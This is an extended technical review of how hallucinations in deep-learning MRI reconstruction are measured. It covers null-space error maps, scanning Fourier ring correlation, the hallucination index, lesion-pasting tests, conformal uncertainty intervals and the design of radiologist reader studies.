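Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18, or 6.8%, that recorded both an image score and a reader assessment on the same data. Among the four largest families of methods, generative models were most often associated with hallucination, but only 11.3% of generative-model studies included readers. The true figures may be higher, because the review relied on labels taken mainly from titles and abstracts. Mai and colleagues did not estimate how often reconstruction software erases a lesion.

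When researchers compare image-quality scores with radiologists' judgments, the scores can mislead. *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (2026) tested networks that sharpen brain scans made of thick slices. One network, SegResNet, was competitive on several simulated benchmarks, but seven neuroradiologists who assessed 44 cases rated the competing network higher. SegResNet's errors were local, such as altered brightness or small structures that were harder to see. Other scores may do somewhat better. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) cites two studies in which SSIM and PSNR matched radiologists' assessments less well than other scores that use a reference.

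A more direct method tests whether a particular lesion survives reconstruction. Researchers reconstruct many scans with and without the lesion, then use a mathematical detector called a model observer to tell them apart. The detector's success rate measures how well the reconstruction preserves that lesion. This approach is decades old, but none of the 263 studies used it. Someone must specify the lesion in advance, so the method doesn't detect invented detail that nobody expected.

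### Null-space error maps

The null-space map of Bhadra and colleagues shows where a reconstruction and its reference differ in the part of the image that the scan did not measure. To compute it for a single coil, the assessor takes the Fourier transform of both images, zeroes every k-space position that the scanner sampled, transforms both back, and subtracts one result from the other. Finally, the assessor blanks the map wherever the reconstruction has no null-space part.

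The raw map is full of faint texture, so Bhadra and colleagues remove the area outside the head, spread the remaining values evenly over the brightness range, and smooth the result. They then keep only the pixels above the 95th percentile and delete any connected region smaller than 100 pixels.

These settings limit what the processed map can show. The percentile cut-off marks the largest errors relative to the rest of the same image, so even an excellent reconstruction can have marked regions. The marked area is therefore a poor way to compare two products. The size limit equals the area of the 10 × 10 lesion in the earlier example, so the map would omit an error of 9 × 9 pixels. Bhadra and colleagues present the procedure only as a simple illustration and suggest adapting it to the diagnostic task.

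With several coils, the sampled and unsampled parts separate less cleanly in k-space. The general method decomposes the whole forward operator, a matrix with about 8.6 billion entries for a 256 × 256 image, eight coils and 4× acceleration. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, point out that a tester may not have the forward operator or the scan details needed to build it.

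### Comparing patches frequency by frequency

Kc and colleagues developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which needs only the reconstruction and a reference image. It compares small patches of the two because a false detail affects a patch more than a whole image. The researchers work at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which reviews imaging software, but they state that their article does not represent FDA policy.

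For each pair of patches, the software takes the Fourier transforms f̂₁ and f̂₂ and groups the values into rings of equal spatial frequency. The correlation in the ring at frequency q is

FRC(q) = Σ f̂₁ f̂₂* / √(Σ|f̂₁|² · Σ|f̂₂|²)

The sums run over all the values in the ring, and the star denotes the complex conjugate. If a ring in the reference holds the values 3 and 4, a reconstruction with 3 and 4 has a correlation of 1, while one with 4 and −3 has a correlation of 0. The correlation normally starts near 1 at low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes, and falls at high frequencies, where noise dominates. The full procedure has four steps:

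1. Choose a patch size and a correlation threshold, such as 0.75.
2. On a few tuning images with known hallucinations, find the frequency at which each hallucinated patch's correlation drops to the threshold.
3. Set the hallucination threshold just above the highest of these frequencies.
4. Move the patch across every test image, and flag each position where the correlation drops to the threshold at or before that frequency.

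For MRI, Kc and colleagues tested the method on the U-Net and the children's brain scans that Bhadra and colleagues had used, with one simulated coil and 3× acceleration. They used one image for tuning and four for testing. They adjusted the settings until the flagged patches overlapped with the tuning image's null-space map, rather than asking experts to mark hallucinations. This gave patches of 48 × 48 pixels, a correlation threshold of 0.75, and a hallucination threshold of 0.16 cycles per pixel for the U-Net and 0.17 for total variation. The highest frequency in the image is 0.5, so a patch passes if it matches the reference up to about a third of that frequency, even if finer details differ.

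The next table gives the results for the four test images, which contain 196 patches. The Hellinger distance is a distribution-based score, and lower values are meant to be better.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Hellinger distance | Patches flagged by sFRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 30.54 | 0.96 | 0.264 | 1.0% |
| Zero-filled, 2× | 29.23 | 0.95 | 0.240 | 11.2% |
| Zero-filled, 3× | 27.67 | 0.92 | 0.233 | 30.6% |
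| U-Net, 3× | 28.18 | 0.93 | 0.230 | 21.9% |
| Total variation, 3× | 28.13 | 0.93 | 0.223 | 21.4% |

The U-Net's SSIM was only 0.03 below that of the full data, but sFRC flagged more than a fifth of its patches. A medical officer helped review the flagged patches, and nearly all contained an anomaly, such as thickened grey matter, a lost sulcus or dark bands. The Hellinger distance ranked the full data last.

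sFRC can flag a patch that is not a hallucination in the strict sense. The zero-filled images had the highest rate of flagged patches, although no trained network or penalty had added anything to them. In these images, sFRC detected fold-over, which a radiologist can often recognise. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that conventional artefacts cause most patches to be flagged.

sFRC also misses errors. In one brain image, both sFRC and the null-space map missed distorted sulci and a narrowing of the white matter. Elsewhere, in a total-variation image, sFRC missed damage to the fornices, a pair of nerve bundles. The null-space map also missed a sulcus that the U-Net had removed. Kc and colleagues did not count all the true and false alarms, so sFRC's sensitivity is unknown.

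Multiplying a patch's values by a constant does not change the correlation, which leaves another gap in the method. If a lesion lies on a uniform background and the software halves its contrast, every frequency component except zero is also halved, and without noise the correlation remains 1 in every ring. The method could therefore miss a faded lesion even if it would detect that one had vanished. Training for low average error can produce this kind of fading, which a separate measurement of lesion contrast would detect.

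In a larger test, on CT, Kc and colleagues trained a generative network on six patients to restore images that had been reduced to a quarter of their pixels in each direction. They tested it on 188 slices from a seventh patient, after tuning the thresholds on five slices from that patient. The method flagged 451 of 12,032 patches when the slices had the same smooth processing as the training images, and 787 when the processing was sharper. The errors included one loop of bowel that had become two, and fat that looked like air. Radiologists treat air in unexpected places as a warning sign.

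A second, more advanced network had better PSNR and SSIM on both sets, but also more flagged patches (502 and 901). Kc and colleagues say the network may have hallucinated more or caused more false alarms. The count also depends heavily on the settings. In another CT test, with a leading reconstruction method, the first settings flagged nothing, while smaller patches and a stricter threshold flagged several regions that contained real errors. A vendor's hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the patch size and both thresholds.

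Tuning with expert labels is also a problem because experts disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for *HalluGen*, and their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The hallucination index and related scores

Distribution-based scores compare collections of images instead of single pairs. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, designed one for diffusion models, which can return a different image each time they run on the same data. Let p be the distribution of the images that the model produces for one true object, and q a reference distribution with a similar noise level that involves no trained model. The index is the Hellinger distance between them:

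H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To estimate it, a tester simulates many noisy measurements of the same object, reconstructs each one, and calculates the mean and noise pattern of the results. For the reference distribution, Tivnan and colleagues take the true image and add the amount of noise expected at the same stage of the diffusion process. They approximate both distributions as Gaussian, which makes the integral easy to calculate.

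If a single pixel's noise has standard deviation σ in both distributions, a shift of d in the mean gives an index of H = √(1 − exp(−d²/8σ²)). With d = 2σ, the index is 0.63. If the model removes more noise, so that σ is a fifth as large in both distributions, the same shift gives an index above 0.99. So the index depends on how much noise remains in the image as well as on the size of the error. If the output has no noise, the index is always 1, which makes it useless for ranking such outputs. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that the index is always 1 in this case, but argue that this is accurate because none of the remaining variation is noise.

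They tested the index on electron microscope images of neurons, with 1,000 test images and 64 noisy versions of each. As the diffusion model removed more noise, the mean squared error fell but the index rose. Tuning such a model for the lowest squared error may therefore increase hallucination, as measured by this index.

The index has practical drawbacks for judging an MRI product. It needs the true image and many simulated scans of it, and averaging it over the whole image can again hide a small false detail. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) extends the index beyond the original type of diffusion model and recommends calculating it on small patches. It concludes that the index still needs substantial research.

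Computing a score on patches does not automatically make it able to detect hallucinations. Before settling on ring correlation, Kc and colleagues tried FID, SSIM and a normalised error on individual patches, and found no pattern that separated hallucinated patches from faithful ones. *CHEM* (2025), whose own method estimates uncertainty, describes another type of score, in which a small network is trained to reproduce a language model's judgements of hallucination. The network's scores correlated well with those from 11 people, which is evidence of agreement with human opinion of the images rather than with a patient's anatomy.

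### Pasting a lesion into the null space

A radiologist who doubts a clinical image usually has no fully sampled scan to compare it with. Iagaru and colleagues propose a test that needs none. It determines whether a specific lesion could be present without leaving a trace in the measurements, given a reconstruction z and a known linear forward operator:

1. Simulate a scan of z and check that it matches the measurements to within the noise.
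2. Take a lesion from another patient's image, move it to the region of interest, and subtract z there. The result, x_det, is the change that would put the lesion into z.
3. Project x_det onto the null space, which removes everything the scanner would have measured.
4. Add what remains to z, blend the edges, and judge whether the new image looks realistic.

If the new image looks realistic and clearly shows the lesion, two different patients could have produced these measurements. The measurements are not enough to determine which one is real, so the software may have missed the lesion. If the projection destroys the lesion, the scanner would have measured it, and Iagaru and colleagues conclude that a data-consistent method cannot have missed it. The same steps can test a suspicious finding by pasting healthy tissue over it. Blending slightly changes the simulated data, but careful blending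 usually keeps the change no larger than the noise.

A destroyed lesion is weaker evidence than this, as the four-pixel scan with one coil shows. Suppose the software returns (3, 1, 3, 1), and a radiologist wants to know whether the first pixel could be 5. The change is (2, 0, 0, 0), and its null-space part is (1, 0, −1, 0), so the test image is (4, 1, 2, 1). No patient looks like that, but the software could still have missed a bright pixel, because (5, 1, 1, 1) also fits the data. The test finds that image only if the pasted change also darkens the third pixel. In a real scan, the tester should therefore also try changes that include the places where fold-over would put the lesion's copies.

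Iagaru and colleagues applied the test to fastMRI brain slices at 8× acceleration, with the central 22 lines of k-space fully sampled. They merged the data from all coils into a single simulated coil and reconstructed the images with a publicly available U-Net. The lesions came from scans that radiologists had annotated.

The projection left a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain, almost unchanged. The image with the cyst looked realistic, but when Iagaru and colleagues simulated a scan of it, the U-Net's reconstruction did not show the cyst. The reconstructions also missed the changes when they added blood vessels, removed them, or replaced the central ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. When they varied the noise in one of these tests, the reconstructions differed by only about 1% of the size of the missing detail, so repeating the scan with the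 same protocol would not have revealed the error.

A larger mass behaved differently because the scanner could detect part of it. The projection therefore changed its appearance considerably, and a data-consistent method could not have hidden the original mass. Iagaru and colleagues found it unclear whether the altered version still looked realistic, but if it did, the U-Net had missed that too.

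These results are for a single coil, and a clinical scanner's coil array would measure more of each lesion. They therefore show how the test works but are a less reliable guide to which lesions a commercial 8× scan would lose. To find that out, a hospital physicist would need to repeat the test with the scanner's actual sensitivity maps and sampling pattern.

Iagaru and colleagues also automated the test by swapping ventricles between images of different patients, since ventricles lie in nearly the same place in most brains. They generated 2,000 pairs of images that were meant to have almost the same data and kept 1,686. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was usually of the same order of magnitude as the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two images. It was rarely as low as the minimum because the U-Net's output typically matched neither image nor the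 midpoint between them.

Iagaru and colleagues built the 1,686 pairs to be ambiguous, so the pairs do not show that the U-Net fails on 84% of scans. They also discarded pairs whose data differed too much, pairs with inconsistent reconstructions, and pairs whose two reconstructions differed too much compared with the swapped detail. The last filter removes cases in which the network distinguished the two images.

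They had to build the pairs because they found none when they searched real fastMRI slices. For the real slices with the closest data, the U-Net's two reconstructions showed the details that distinguished the original images, so the differences in the data were more than noise. This is mildly reassuring, but the search was very unlikely to succeed. Every k-space sample depends on the whole slice, so two patients would need nearly identical measurements of all the anatomy in it, including the parts unrelated to the lesion. Iagaru and colleagues avoided this problem in satellite images by searching small patches, since each low-resolution pixel depends only on its neighbours.

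### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Needs a reference image | Works on one scan | Finds invented detail | Finds missing detail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMSE and PSNR | Yes | Yes | Only if large | Only if large | Small errors vanish in the average |
| SSIM | Yes | Yes | Only if large | Only if large | Background noise can outweigh a lesion |
| Null-space error map | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the unmeasured part | Partly | Hard to compute for many coils |
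| sFRC | Yes | Yes, after tuning | Yes, with misses | If erased, less reliably if faded | Also flags ordinary artefacts, and results depend on the thresholds |
| Hallucination index | Yes, the true image | No, needs repeated simulated scans | Gives a total, not a location | Gives a total, not a location | Always 1 for noise-free outputs |
| Detail pasting | No | Yes, with a library of lesions | Shows whether a finding could be false | Shows whether a lesion could be hidden | Tests only the details someone thinks of, and a person must judge realism |

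## Estimating the uncertainty of a reconstruction

A radiologist reading a fast scan normally sees one image, even when several images fit the measurements. Pasting a lesion into the null space tests one suspicion at a time, but software could also mark doubtful regions on every scan. It could generate many plausible images and show where they differ, or use its errors on earlier scans to estimate a margin of error for each new image.

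### Drawing many images from one scan

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so repeated runs on the same measurements can produce different images. Ideally, the images follow the posterior distribution, which gives each possible image the probability that it is the patient's, given the data. Suppose again that nine in ten patients with the single-coil data (8, 4) have the image (3, 1, 3, 1) and the tenth has (5, 1, 1, 1). A model that samples the posterior correctly returns (5, 1, 1, 1) in a tenth of its runs.

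Each run takes many steps. In a simple version, one step turns the noisy image xₜ into a less noisy image xₜ₋₁:

z = D(xₜ)

x̂ = z + A⁺(y − Az)

xₜ₋₁ = x̂ + σₜ₋₁n

The trained network D first estimates the clean image z. The data-consistency correction then uses the pseudoinverse A⁺ to make the smallest change to the image that removes the mismatch with the measurements y. Finally, the sampler adds new random noise n at a lower level σₜ₋₁, so that later steps can still change the image.

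If D estimates (4.8, 1, 1.6, 1) in the four-pixel scan, the first and third pixels add up to 6.4, but their measured total is 6. The correction subtracts 0.2 from each and gives (4.6, 1, 1.4, 1). The difference between the two pixels stays at 3.2, so only the network and the random noise determine whether the run ends at (5, 1, 1, 1) or (3, 1, 3, 1).

After many runs, the software maps the spread at each pixel. With a correct sampler, the standard deviation in this example is 0.6 at the first and third pixels and zero at the other two. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) presents variance maps from 100 reconstructions per scan, and the variance rose with the acceleration factor, as it should. According to the paper, these samples only approximate the posterior, partly because the algorithm relies on heuristics.

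### Spread in the wrong place

Many samplers take only a partial step towards the data, so their images can differ even in k-space values that the scanner measured. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Measured-Subspace Consistency*, measured this spread on fastMRI scans separately at sampled and unsampled k-space positions, with eight runs per scan. They then added one correction after the last step, which puts the measured values back into each coil's k-space and recombines the coils.

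For diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used method with a partial step, the correction cut the spread at the sampled positions from 30.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ on knee images at 8× acceleration, and kept 99.3% of the spread at the unsampled positions. On five kinds of brain image reconstructed by a model trained only on knees, the median reduction was 16.5-fold.

The corrected map is easier to interpret, but the correction also removes some legitimate uncertainty, because measured values contain noise. The correction does little to reduce hallucination, since any detail that the model had invented in the null space remained. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio on the knees stayed at 30.91 dB.

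Errors in the assumed forward operator A, such as wrong coil sensitivity maps, have to be handled differently. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, Shangguan and Goyal (2026) reduce the penalty for mismatches that plausible errors in A could explain. They report better reconstructions and better predictions from sets of samples across six imaging problems, including MRI.

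### Why a small spread can accompany a large error

Even a perfect sampler gives little warning of a rare image. If only one in a thousand patients with the data (8, 4) has the image (5, 1, 1, 1), the correct standard deviation at the first pixel is 0.06, although the error for that patient is 2. About 90% of the time, 100 runs would miss the rare image entirely and the map would be blank.

A real sampler can also have the wrong probabilities. If the training set contained no patient with (5, 1, 1, 1), every run may return (3, 1, 3, 1), because all the runs share the same gap in training. The choice of algorithm can also affect the estimated uncertainty. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which diffusion methods with similar image quality gave qualitatively different variances.

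Simulation-based calibration tests a sampler on scans for which the true image is known. For each scan, the tester draws 99 images from the sampler and ranks the true value of some quantity, such as the brightness of a region, among the 99 sampled values. Over many scans, each of the 100 possible ranks should be equally common. If the true value is too often the highest or lowest, the samples' spread is too small. A sampler that ignored the scan and returned images of random patients would also pass, so accuracy has to be tested as well.

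Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from MRI in *CUTE-MRI*, although they used a variational autoencoder, a faster type of generative model. They generated 20 images per knee scan, measured the volume of the cartilage behind the kneecap in each, and took an interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean. If the spread were correct and bell-shaped, about 68% of the true volumes would lie inside the interval, but only 17.6% did. For the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out per beat, the figure was 20.0%. The test was harsh because the software ended each simulated scan once the interval was narrow enough, which favours intervals that are narrow by mistake.

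### Conformal prediction with 99 scans

Conformal prediction sets the margin from observed errors. Suppose software estimates cartilage volume from a fast scan, and a hospital has 99 patients who also had a full scan and whose data played no part in training. With an error allowance of 10%, the procedure is:

1. For each of the 99 patients, calculate a score, here the absolute difference between the volumes from the fast scan and the full scan.
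2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest score as the margin q. If the product is not a whole number, round it up.
4. For a new patient, report the estimate plus or minus q.

If q is 0.4 cm³ and the estimate is 3.1 cm³, the interval runs from 2.7 to 3.5 cm³.

The method assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the network is bad, because a worse network gets a wider margin.

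To let the margin vary between patients, the software can divide each error by the standard deviation of the sampled images. If the 90th smallest ratio is 4, the new interval is the mean plus or minus four standard deviations. This calibration corrects a standard deviation that is too small on average, but not one that is too small only for a particular kind of patient.

The interval is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 90%, averaged over the random choice of both the calibration patients and the new patient. Once the hospital has chosen its 99 calibration patients, the coverage for future patients typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

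The guarantee does not apply to an individual patient, and Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) note in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* that a guarantee for each particular scan is generally impossible. If 5% of patients have a torn meniscus, the intervals could be wrong for every one of them and still reach 90% coverage overall if they are right for about 95% of the others. The guarantee also no longer holds if a new scanner or protocol breaks exchangeability, which it can do. The hospital would then have to collect new full scans and calibrate again.

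### How much a pixel map can miss

The usual approach for a whole image gives each pixel an interval and allows some share of the pixels to fall outside their intervals. In a 320 × 320 image, which has 102,400 pixels, a 10% allowance permits 10,240 such errors. That is enough to cover 102 lesions of 10 × 10 pixels, and the allowance doesn't prevent the errors from clustering in a single lesion. Air around the body loosens the allowance further. If air fills 40% of the image and its pixels always lie inside their intervals, one in six of the remaining pixels can be wrong.

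Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, built uncertainty maps for the end-to-end variational network. Two U-Nets take the finished image and predict a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Their training loss penalises underestimates and overestimates unequally. For a limit that should lie above 95% of the true values, for example, it penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. Calibration then multiplies both limits' distances from the image by the same factor. On brain scans this factor was 1.31 at 2× acceleration, 1.54 at 4× and 1.87 at 10×, so the uncalibrated intervals were too narrow, especially at high acceleration.

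At 4× acceleration, the correlation between interval width and true error was 0.91 on brains and 0.80 on knees. A network trained to predict the size of the error directly reached only 0.69 and 0.24. However, Giannakopoulos and colleagues blurred the maps of interval width and error before comparing them, and without blurring the correlation on brains fell to 0.39. Interval width therefore indicates error much more reliably over regions than at individual pixels. The intended coverage of the intervals is also unclear, because the article sets α to 90% but its formulas define α as the share of pixels allowed to fall outside their intervals.

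In the example images, the intervals widened around several brain lesions and around an artificial bright lesion unlike the training data, but stayed narrow at a meniscal tear that the network had reconstructed well. This suggests that the map indicates likely error rather than disease. The U-Nets receive only the finished image, so if the reconstruction removes a lesion completely, the patient gets the same map as a healthy patient with the same image. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unreliable when the reconstruction network is confidently wrong.

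*Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) instead bounds a score for the whole image, such as its peak signal-to-noise ratio or structural similarity, without needing a reference image for the new scan. This could reveal a reconstruction that is poor overall, but it would not reveal an erased lesion that lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.07 dB.

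### Intervals for a diagnosis or a measurement

An interval around the result that a doctor will use is easier to act on. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect meniscal tears in fastMRI knee images and put an interval around its output, a number between 0 and 1. With a chosen probability, the interval contains the output that the classifier would have given for the fully sampled image. If that output is 0.7, an interval from 0.68 to 0.72 means that the fast scan added little uncertainty, but the classifier may still be wrong about the tear.

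At 8× acceleration with a 95% target, average coverage over 10,000 random splits of 2,188 images was very close to 95%. The splits were by image rather than by patient, so slices from the same knee could be in both the calibration and test sets. This overlap makes the experiment a weaker test of how the method would perform on new patients.

Wen and colleagues also simulated a scan that starts at 16× and collects more data until the interval is narrower than 0.1. They tested this on eight knees outside the calibration set, with an error allowance of 1%.

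| Type of interval | Average acceleration | Classifier output for the full image lay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Same width for every scan | 2.0× | 99.1% |
| Scaled by the standard deviation of 32 sampled images | 5.2× | 99.2% |
| Based on percentiles of 32 sampled images | 6.8× | 98.7% |

Intervals that adapt to the patient thus allowed much faster scans at about the same coverage. But *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a flaw in the stopping rule. The guarantee holds for each stage of the scan separately, but stopping at the first narrow interval also selects intervals that are narrow by mistake. In a simulation that stopped according to a bound on image quality, coverage among the accepted scans was lower than guaranteed.

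The solution is to calibrate the intervals so that, with the chosen probability, those for all stages are correct at once. The guarantee then holds at whichever stage the scan stops, but the average acceleration is lower. The same method can cover several diagnoses at once. For five knee abnormalities at 8× acceleration, with a target of 90%, all five classifier outputs lay inside their intervals in 90.0% of cases.

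Fischer and colleagues applied conformal calibration to their cartilage and heart measurements, again with a target of 90%. Coverage rose from 17.6% to 61.1% for the knee and from 20.0% to 85.7% for the heart. Without calibration, the software had stopped every knee scan at 32×, with an average error of 0.91 cm³. Calibration reduced the average stopping point to 4.35× and the average error to 0.42 cm³.

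They attribute the remaining shortfall to a probable distribution shift between the calibration and test scans. The stopping flaw is another likely cause, since they calibrated each acceleration separately. The heart study also had too few calibration scans for its target coverage. It had five, but the procedure requires the sixth smallest score, and using the largest of the five guarantees only 83% coverage. The knee study had ten calibration scans, just enough for a 90% guarantee, so the size of its calibration set alone is unlikely to explain its 61% coverage.

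### CHEM: intervals for edges and textures

*CHEM* (Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, December 2025) applies conformal prediction to image features instead of pixels. It uses wavelets or shearlets (which resemble wavelets but also respond to direction) so that a false edge or texture shows up in a few large coefficients.

Conformalised quantile regression gives each coefficient an interval by estimating a range and then adjusting it using errors on calibration images. Here the adjustment is chosen so that the interval contains the true coefficient at least 99% of the time. The score is the average distance by which the true coefficients fall outside their intervals, with each distance capped. For example, if a reconstructed coefficient is 0.5 with a margin of 0.2, its interval ends at 0.7, so a true value of 0.9 lies 0.2 outside it. Calculating the score requires the true image,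 so researchers can use it to compare networks before use but not to warn a radiologist about a new patient.

The two experiments used galaxy images and photographs, not MRI. In the first, networks sharpened blurred galaxy images. A small wavelet-like network with 21,673 parameters had a squared error similar to that of a U-Net with 7.8 million, but a much better CHEM score. Beyond a certain point in training, the U-Net hallucinated more by this measure as its training loss fell further. In the second, networks enlarged photographs fourfold. Diffusion posterior sampling did well on average squared error but had some of the worst CHEM outliers.

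The CHEM score measures errors that are unusually large for a given network, because the calibration adapts to each network's usual errors. An inaccurate network can therefore have a low score. For example, if a network got every coefficient wrong by exactly 0.5, its margins would widen to 0.5 and its score would be zero.

To explain why U-shaped networks hallucinate, *CHEM* derives limits on how accurately they can approximate a map from input images to true images. One part of the upper limit grows when the scene is rough or the pixel grid is coarse. The other is proportional to

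t³ / (LK log(K/L))^(1/t)

where t is the number of pixels, and L and K set the number of layers and parameters. On this account, hallucination becomes more likely when images get larger and the network does not. A matching lower limit shows that no network of a given size can be accurate on every possible input.

For real images, the formula has little practical meaning. With 320 × 320 pixels, t³ is about 10¹⁵, and doubling K lowers the term by less than a thousandth of a percent. The limits also cover every kind of error, including blur, so they do not show that U-shaped networks hallucinate more than other designs. Most importantly for MRI, the theory assumes that similar inputs have similar true images. The paper acknowledges that ill-posed problems violate this assumption and argues that regularisation restores stability, but regularisation only selects one of the images that fit the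 data.

### Whether the warnings help radiologists

Giannakopoulos and colleagues compared their maps with reference images rather than radiologists' readings. Wen and colleagues used a classifier in place of a radiologist, and Fischer and colleagues used automatic measurements. These studies show how well the warnings track errors, but not whether radiologists would make fewer mistakes if they saw them.

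A map of the uncertainty at each pixel may not help much. Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that such maps often show little except that uncertainty is higher near edges than in smooth regions. The standard deviation can be the same when only half the sampled images show a tear as when all of them show it with different noise. A radiologist would need to know which is the case, and could tell more easily from a few of the sampled images than from their standard deviation.

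A useful trial would have radiologists read the same fast scans with and without the uncertainty map, including scans where the software erased or invented a lesion. Researchers should count missed lesions and false alarms separately. Readers could learn to ignore a map that often marks harmless edges, and a blank map over an erased lesion could make them more confident in a wrong image.

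## Comparing with conventional scans in patients

Before a hospital replaces its conventional scans, it needs to know whether radiologists will make the same diagnoses from the fast ones. Researchers test this with a reader study, in which radiologists read both kinds of scan without knowing which is which.

### How to build a reader study

Patients differ from one another far more than two reconstructions of the same knee do, so each patient should have both the conventional and the fast scan. Researchers should vary which scan comes first, because the patient may move or tire between them and an injected contrast agent keeps spreading through the tissue. They can also scan once and reconstruct the data twice, or delete part of the data from a full scan to simulate a fast one, though simulation leaves out anything that goes wrong in a real fast acquisition. *The current status of AI-accelerated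 MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 studies of commercial products, 16 of which relied on simulation.

Readers should see the two versions in separate sessions, weeks apart and in random order, so that they don't remember the case. Side-by-side viewing is good for comparing sharpness but bad for testing detection, because a reader who sees an obvious lesion in one image knows where to look in the other.

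The diagnosis should come from a source other than the two scans being compared, such as surgery, a tissue sample or later scans. Suppose that 100 patients each have one small lesion, that the conventional scan and the fast scan each show 90 of the lesions, and that 85 appear on both. If the conventional scan is the standard, the fast scan seems to miss five lesions and show five false ones, which are in fact real. The five lesions that neither scan shows are not counted. Both scans find 90% of the lesions, but the fast scan's apparent sensitivity is 85 out of 90, or 94%. Surgery gives a more reliable diagnosis, but surgeons mostly operate on patients whose scans already look abnormal.

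The study also needs enough small and faint lesions, since a reconstruction is most likely to lose these. In the review by Haller and colleagues, 87 of the 93 studies rated image quality by eye, but only 27 clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions.

### Non-inferiority and interchangeability

A small study will rarely find a significant difference between two scans, even if one is worse. Researchers who want to show that a fast scan is good enough therefore have to decide in advance how much worse it may be.

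In a non-inferiority study, this margin applies to a measure of accuracy such as sensitivity, the share of real lesions that readers find. Suppose readers find 90% of tears on conventional scans and 88% on fast ones, and the margin is five percentage points. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 0 points, the fast scan passes. If it runs from −7 to +3, the fast scan fails, although the difference is not statistically significant.

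The number of patients with the lesion that such a study needs is roughly

n = 7.84 d / m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of lesions that readers find on only one of the two scans. The formula assumes that the scans are equally good and gives the study an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. With d = 0.1, a margin of five points takes about 310 patients with the lesion, and a margin of one point takes about 7,800.

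An interchangeability study doesn't need an independent diagnosis. It compares how often two radiologists disagree when both read the conventional scan with how often they disagree when one reads the fast scan instead. If they disagree on 10 of 100 patients in the first situation and 13 in the second, switching scans adds three percentage points of disagreement. The scans count as interchangeable if the upper confidence limit for this increase is below the margin.

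Early comparisons used knee MRI. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, Recht, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) simulated fast scans from the data of 108 patients and had six radiologists read the images. The simulated scans were about 3.5 times as fast as full sampling, but only 1.9 times as fast as the hospital's usual protocol. They concluded that substituting the fast scans for conventional ones would lead to discordant opinions at most 4% of the time for any feature of the knee. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested real fast scans in *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI*. Their 170 patients had a conventional examination and then one that took little more than half as long, and six radiologists detected abnormalities equally well on both.

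AuntMinnie reports on a stroke study by Altmann and colleagues with 211 participants, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. At a 5% threshold, scans with learned reconstruction were interchangeable with conventional scans on most measures.

These are among the better designs in the field, but a margin calculated over all patients can allow the fast scan to miss many cases of a rare lesion. If 4% of patients have a certain kind of tear and the fast scan misses every one, disagreement rises by at most four percentage points, which is within a margin of five. In a group like the stroke participants, 5% is about 10 people. If the fast scan hid the strokes of 10 stroke patients, it would have missed 13% of the strokes.

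### Shorter scans of the brain and spine

Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, compared Siemens's Deep Resolve with conventional scanning in 26 patients at one hospital. Across 113 pairs of sequences, mostly of the brain and spine, the average time per sequence fell from 110.8 to 53.7 seconds with Deep Resolve. Four neuroradiologists viewed each pair side by side and scored it from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the Deep Resolve scan. The average scores were 3.56 for overall preference, 3.33 for diagnostic quality and 3.07 for artefacts.

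Agreement between readers was poor, with an intraclass correlation between 0.06 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean the scores are unrelated. Lyo and colleagues infer that the two kinds of image are functionally equivalent. Equivalence could explain the poor agreement, and one reader described some of the choices as "splitting hairs". But readers also disagree when they value different things in an image. The study had no equivalence margin and did not test whether readers found the same lesions on both scans. In written comments, readers noted that grey and white matter were harder to tell apart on some fast T1-weighted brain images.

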